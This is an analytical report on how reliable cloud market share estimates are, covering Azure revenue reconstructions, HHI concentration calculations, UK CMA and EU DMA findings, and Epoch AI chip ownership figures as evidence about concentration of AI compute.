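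Synergy's estimate for the third quarter of 2024 is perhaps the most impressive, since it predates even the "more than $75 billion" figure. TheCUBE Research's estimate that autumn, nearly $69 billion for calendar 2024, was less accurate. Azure's revenue in the second half of that year was $33.4 billion on the current definition. If each of the first two quarters was smaller than the third, the total for the year was below $65.4 billion. Even with 3% added to that total for the products removed from the definition in 2026, the estimate would be too high.

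Synergy's implied revenue is too high in three quarters and too low in the other three. If Synergy had counted a fixed proportion of Azure, its estimates would have been either all too high or all too low.

As a result, small movements in Synergy's published shares are unreliable. Microsoft's published share rose from 20% to 21% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, but Azure's revenue as a proportion of Synergy's market total fell from 20.9% to 20.3%. The year-on-year comparison is safer, as both measures fell by about a point between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026.

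Synergy may have since corrected some of the early errors. It originally put the market at $106.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, but the 55% growth it reported a year later implies about $108.4 billion. Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone* gave almost $99 billion for the second quarter of 2025, while the growth rate in its July 2026 release implies about $100 billion. These revisions could include a higher estimate for Microsoft, but the free releases do not give revised revenue for each company.

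The third quarter of 2026 is a different kind of test because Synergy published its figures after Microsoft had reported Azure's actual revenue. Synergy still appears to have counted at least $0.3 billion less than the reported $33.2 billion, probably because it deliberately left out some services. These may include virtual desktops, since Microsoft counts them in Azure while Gartner lists rented desktops separately from both IaaS and PaaS.

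### What the test leaves open

A close match does not prove that an analyst counted the right services. Microsoft's new Azure line differs from the markets that Synergy and Omdia measure, and the line they were trying to estimate in 2025 still included GitHub and the healthcare products. An analyst could have undercounted one service, overcounted another and still reached nearly the right total. The recast figures also start in July 2024, so they cannot show whether Synergy's older share of 23% was accurate for the services it counted at the time.

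The test also checks only Microsoft's revenue, and an error in the market total would still make its share wrong.

Microsoft still does not split Azure revenue into IaaS and PaaS. Gartner estimated Microsoft's share of the IaaS market at 23.9% in 2024, which implies IaaS revenue of about $41 billion. Azure's revenue that year was less than $65.4 billion on the current definition, so Gartner must have counted the equivalent of at least 63% of it as IaaS. This is close to the roughly 60% for AWS, but nothing in Microsoft's accounts can confirm it.

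Microsoft also does not disclose Azure's profit. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) lists operating income of $17.8 billion for AWS, $11.1 billion for Google Cloud and $40.6 billion under the heading "Microsoft Azure". The article says the last figure is for the whole "Agents and Infra" segment, which also includes Microsoft 365 and server software. Microsoft's new reporting gives no separate margin for Azure (eWeek, *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*).

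Microsoft also doesn't report how much of Azure's revenue comes from OpenAI, one of its largest customers. According to ServerNews, analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026. Azure's recast revenue grew by $29.3 billion that year, so OpenAI would have spent nearly $15 billion more on Azure than the year before. Microsoft used to publish how much AI services contributed to Azure's growth, which was 11 of 34 percentage points in the second quarter of 2024. It had stopped by October 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft.

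## Which figures are used in arguments about compute concentration, and what can they support?

UK and EU regulators have each investigated whether Amazon and Microsoft are too powerful in cloud computing. Neither regulator cites Synergy, Omdia, Gartner or IDC in the documents that summarize its findings.

### What the regulators relied on

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) calculated its own market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) combined. Its *Cloud services market investigation Summary of final decision* (2025) gives them as ranges. In 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of IaaS, and Google had 5% to 10%. In PaaS, Microsoft had 20% to 30%, Amazon 10% to 20% and Google 5% to 10%.

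The CMA's estimate of Microsoft's share of IaaS is at least six points higher than the 23.9% in Gartner's worldwide table. Removing Alibaba and Huawei, which do most of their business in Asia, from Gartner's table would raise Microsoft's share only to about 27%, and would raise Amazon's to more than 42%, above the CMA's range. Microsoft therefore appears stronger in Europe than in the rest of the world, and Amazon weaker, unless the CMA and Gartner define IaaS differently.

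The CMA lowered its estimate of Amazon's share during the investigation. Its provisional findings put Amazon at 40% to 50% of IaaS, according to Lewis Silkin's *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025). In the summary of its final decision, the CMA does not explain the lower range, although it notes that Amazon's share had fallen since 2020.

The CMA relied on more than market shares when it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each held "significant unilateral market power". Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and data on capacity and new customers suggested that their lead would last. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, UK customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

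The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider special rules for both companies. In March 2026 the CMA's board put off the cloud investigations needed for such rules and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA also accepted voluntary commitments on cloud services, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*.

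In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places extra obligations on the largest digital platforms. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (European Commission, 2026) calls them the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU but gives no market share for either. Neither service meets the law's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on other evidence, such as high switching costs and investment that seems to have outpaced competitors'.

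*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of a draft decision. November passed without an announcement. On December 6, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that two unnamed sources still expected the Commission to designate both services.

The two regulators also disagree about AI. In July 2025, the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud provider and had not yet materially changed competition. Eleven months later, the Commission described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". The market may have changed in the meantime, but the Commission's press release contains no data for a comparison.

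### Is the market "highly concentrated"?

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. The threshold was 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines.

The five companies Gartner names produce an index of about 2,140 for 2024 on their own. The remaining 17.9% of the market adds at most 70 points, because no company outside the five is larger than Huawei. For Synergy Research Group's third quarter of 2024, the squares of 31, 20 and 13 add up to 1,530, and including plausible shares for smaller firms brings the total to just under 1,600. The table repeats the calculation for the other sources.

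| Source and period | Market | Largest firms alone | Whole market, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, 2024 | IaaS, UK and EEA | at least 1,825 (three firms) | above 1,800 |
| Gartner, 2024 | IaaS, worldwide | 2,142 (five firms) | 2,140–2,210 |
| Omdia, Q4 2025 | IaaS, PaaS | 1,652 (three firms) | about 1,700 |
| Synergy, Q3 2024 | IaaS, PaaS, hosted private cloud | 1,530 (three firms) | about 1,580 |
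| Synergy, Q3 2026 | same | 1,293 (three firms) | about 1,360 |
| IDC, 2023 | IaaS, PaaS, SaaS | 436 (two firms) | 700 at most |

By the 2023 standard, the market was therefore highly concentrated in 2024 on Gartner's figures but not on Synergy's. Even if Synergy had rounded all three shares down and the rest of the market consisted of firms as large as Alibaba, its index would be about 1,750, still below the threshold.

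Narrowing the scope slightly, to public cloud alone, would bring the index close to the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Synergy put the three largest providers at 68% of public cloud, compared with 64% of its whole market. If their relative sizes were the same in both, the index for public cloud would be roughly 1,780. By the 2010 standard, though, none of the four research firms' markets would count as highly concentrated.

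The 1,800 threshold comes from merger review, where US agencies also consider how much a deal would raise the index. No merger is at issue here, so the threshold is only a reference point.

Competition authorities also define a market differently from research firms. They ask, for example, whether enough customers would switch to something else if every provider of rented servers raised its prices by 5% to make the increase unprofitable. Neither Gartner nor Synergy tests this. They group services by type, which helps a company plan its sales but doesn't show which services compete with each other.

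The CMA's evidence supports defining the market narrowly. The CMA assessed IaaS and PaaS separately and found that independent PaaS sellers put little competitive pressure on IaaS providers, partly because those sellers need IaaS to run their own products. Gartner's scope is therefore closer than Synergy's to the market the CMA examined.

But the CMA separated AI computing from the rest of IaaS. It found that infrastructure built on "accelerated compute" (AI chips and similar processors) was not a substitute for other infrastructure, and that only a few customers used it, mainly AI developers. A company that trains models cannot switch to ordinary web servers. The CMA considered Amazon, Microsoft and Google strong in this area and other cloud providers significantly weaker, but its summary gives no market shares for accelerated compute. Gartner's free figures for AI-optimized IaaS don't include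 company shares either.

### From revenue to chips

Cloud market shares combine revenue from AI and ordinary computing. Two providers with $10 billion in sales have equal market shares even if one mostly hosts websites and the other mostly rents out AI chips. Revenue also depends on price, so a provider that charges $4 an hour for a chip earns twice as much as one that charges $2 for the same chip, without having more computing power.

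The largest omission from cloud market share estimates is the computing that companies keep for their own use. Meta is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but it does not appear in any cloud ranking because it has no cloud division. Google keeps some of its chips for its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and for its advertising business.

The research organization Epoch AI estimates chip ownership directly. Its *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. Google has the largest share of computing power, although it ranks third in cloud revenue.

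In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturers' revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers and converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors. For example, a newer Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion uses peak speeds from the chips' specifications, but real performance depends on the task.

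Dividing up Nvidia's chips is the most uncertain step. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue, but Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to split that half among them. The ownership figures therefore depend partly on the same kind of commercial research as the cloud market shares. Epoch AI checks the split against each company's equipment spending, and it reflects the uncertainty by running simulations and reporting a median with a 90% range.

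The totals also leave out smuggled chips and include chips that manufacturers have delivered but data centers have not yet switched on. Epoch AI cannot assign a significant minority of chips to any named owner. The five companies' share was about two-thirds in its newsletter, up from around 60%, but 71% on its data page. Both sources show a similar increase, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact level.

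Chip ownership is not clearly more concentrated than cloud revenue when measured by the HHI. If Google has 25% and the other four companies share 46%, the five together contribute about 1,150 to 1,700 points, depending on how equal the other four are. That range overlaps the Synergy and Omdia results. It is lower than Gartner's figure for IaaS, although other chip owners would add some points.

### AI developers in the cloud rankings

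AI developers now appear in the market shares. For the third quarter of 2026, Haranas lists SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, with 3% of Synergy's market, and Anthropic with 2%. OpenAI has around 1%. The implied revenue is about $5 billion for SpaceX and $3.4 billion for Anthropic.

Double counting could inflate the market total. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 for access to a model, and Anthropic pays Google $60 for the chips that run it. If an analyst counts both payments, the total rises by $160, even though the law firm spent only $100 and only one set of chips did the work. If Google had rented those chips from SpaceX for $40, the total would rise by $200. The amounts are invented, but the business relationships are real. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

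Synergy Research Group's free releases give no rule for such payments. Synergy has counted Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers since at least July 2026, when it named them among the fastest-growing second-tier companies.

Counting the same computing twice could account for much of the apparent decline in the three largest providers' combined share, which fell from 63% to 61% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Removing all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue from the market total would bring the combined share back to about 63%, though each provider's share would change only slightly. This is an upper limit on the effect, because Synergy may already exclude some of the double-counted revenue, and the 2025 total probably included some of it too.

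Which payment to remove depends on the question. An analyst would count Anthropic's revenue and leave out its payment to its supplier to find out who sells to the final customer, but would count only the supplier payment to find out who owns the machines. Epoch AI takes the second approach and credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them.

The same problem can make a large provider look bigger than it is. Microsoft rents some computing power from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. The sales count towards Azure's revenue and Microsoft's market share, but another company owns the chips.

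### Do the shares show control over AI?

One argument for treating cloud shares as evidence of control over AI is that leading developers depend on a few suppliers. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The Commission says that AWS and Azure seem to keep much of the new demand created by AI within their own ecosystems. If a few companies provide the computing that leading developers need, they could influence who gets it and at what price.

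The CMA found that two cloud companies each had market power and that smaller rivals offered a narrower range of services. Steptoe, a law firm, objects that cloud computing has no single monopoly supplier, but the CMA did not claim that it had one. Steptoe cites Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba as active competitors, and chipmakers as other powerful companies in the supply chain. A customer that needs rented computing cannot replace Azure with a chipmaker's products unless it is prepared to build and run a data center. The point about chipmakers is stronger in a debate about AI, because a supplier like Nvidia could have great influence over computing power without ranking high in any cloud market.

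Neoclouds provide another counterargument. Nine of them were among Synergy's 40 largest providers in the second quarter of 2026, and ServerNews reports that their rapid growth is weakening the established companies. But CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has only 2% of the market. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CRN that many of the newcomers would struggle to become profitable and that he expected consolidation.

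Amazon's falling share is also weaker evidence of an opening market than it appears. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three. The HHI fell because the leaders became more equal in size, while their combined share hardly changed. Synergy Research Group put that combined share at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, the same as in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates show the largest chip owners gaining share through the end of 2025, but its published trend does not yet cover 2026, when the decline in Synergy's figures began.

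The providers' objections are mostly about regulation. Amazon argued that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that more rules could discourage investment, while Microsoft described the European cloud sector as innovative, according to Stan. These claims could be true even if the market is highly concentrated, so they don't contradict the market share estimates. The CMA considered the overlap with the Data Act and argued that tailoring rules to each company would reduce the risk of conflict with it.

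A better objection to the control argument is that cloud providers and AI developers depend on each other. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 (range 1.3 to 2.2 million), and Google DeepMind 1.6 million (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). OpenAI may therefore have had access to more computing power than any other AI developer while owning very little of it.

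OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the fourth quarter is at least as large as the third, the market Synergy measures will be worth at least $608 billion for the year, so OpenAI could account for up to 8% of it. A customer of that size can bargain with its suppliers and divide its orders among them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown interest in owning more of their computing, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. In an ownership table, those chips would count as Anthropic's rather than Google's, although Google designed them.
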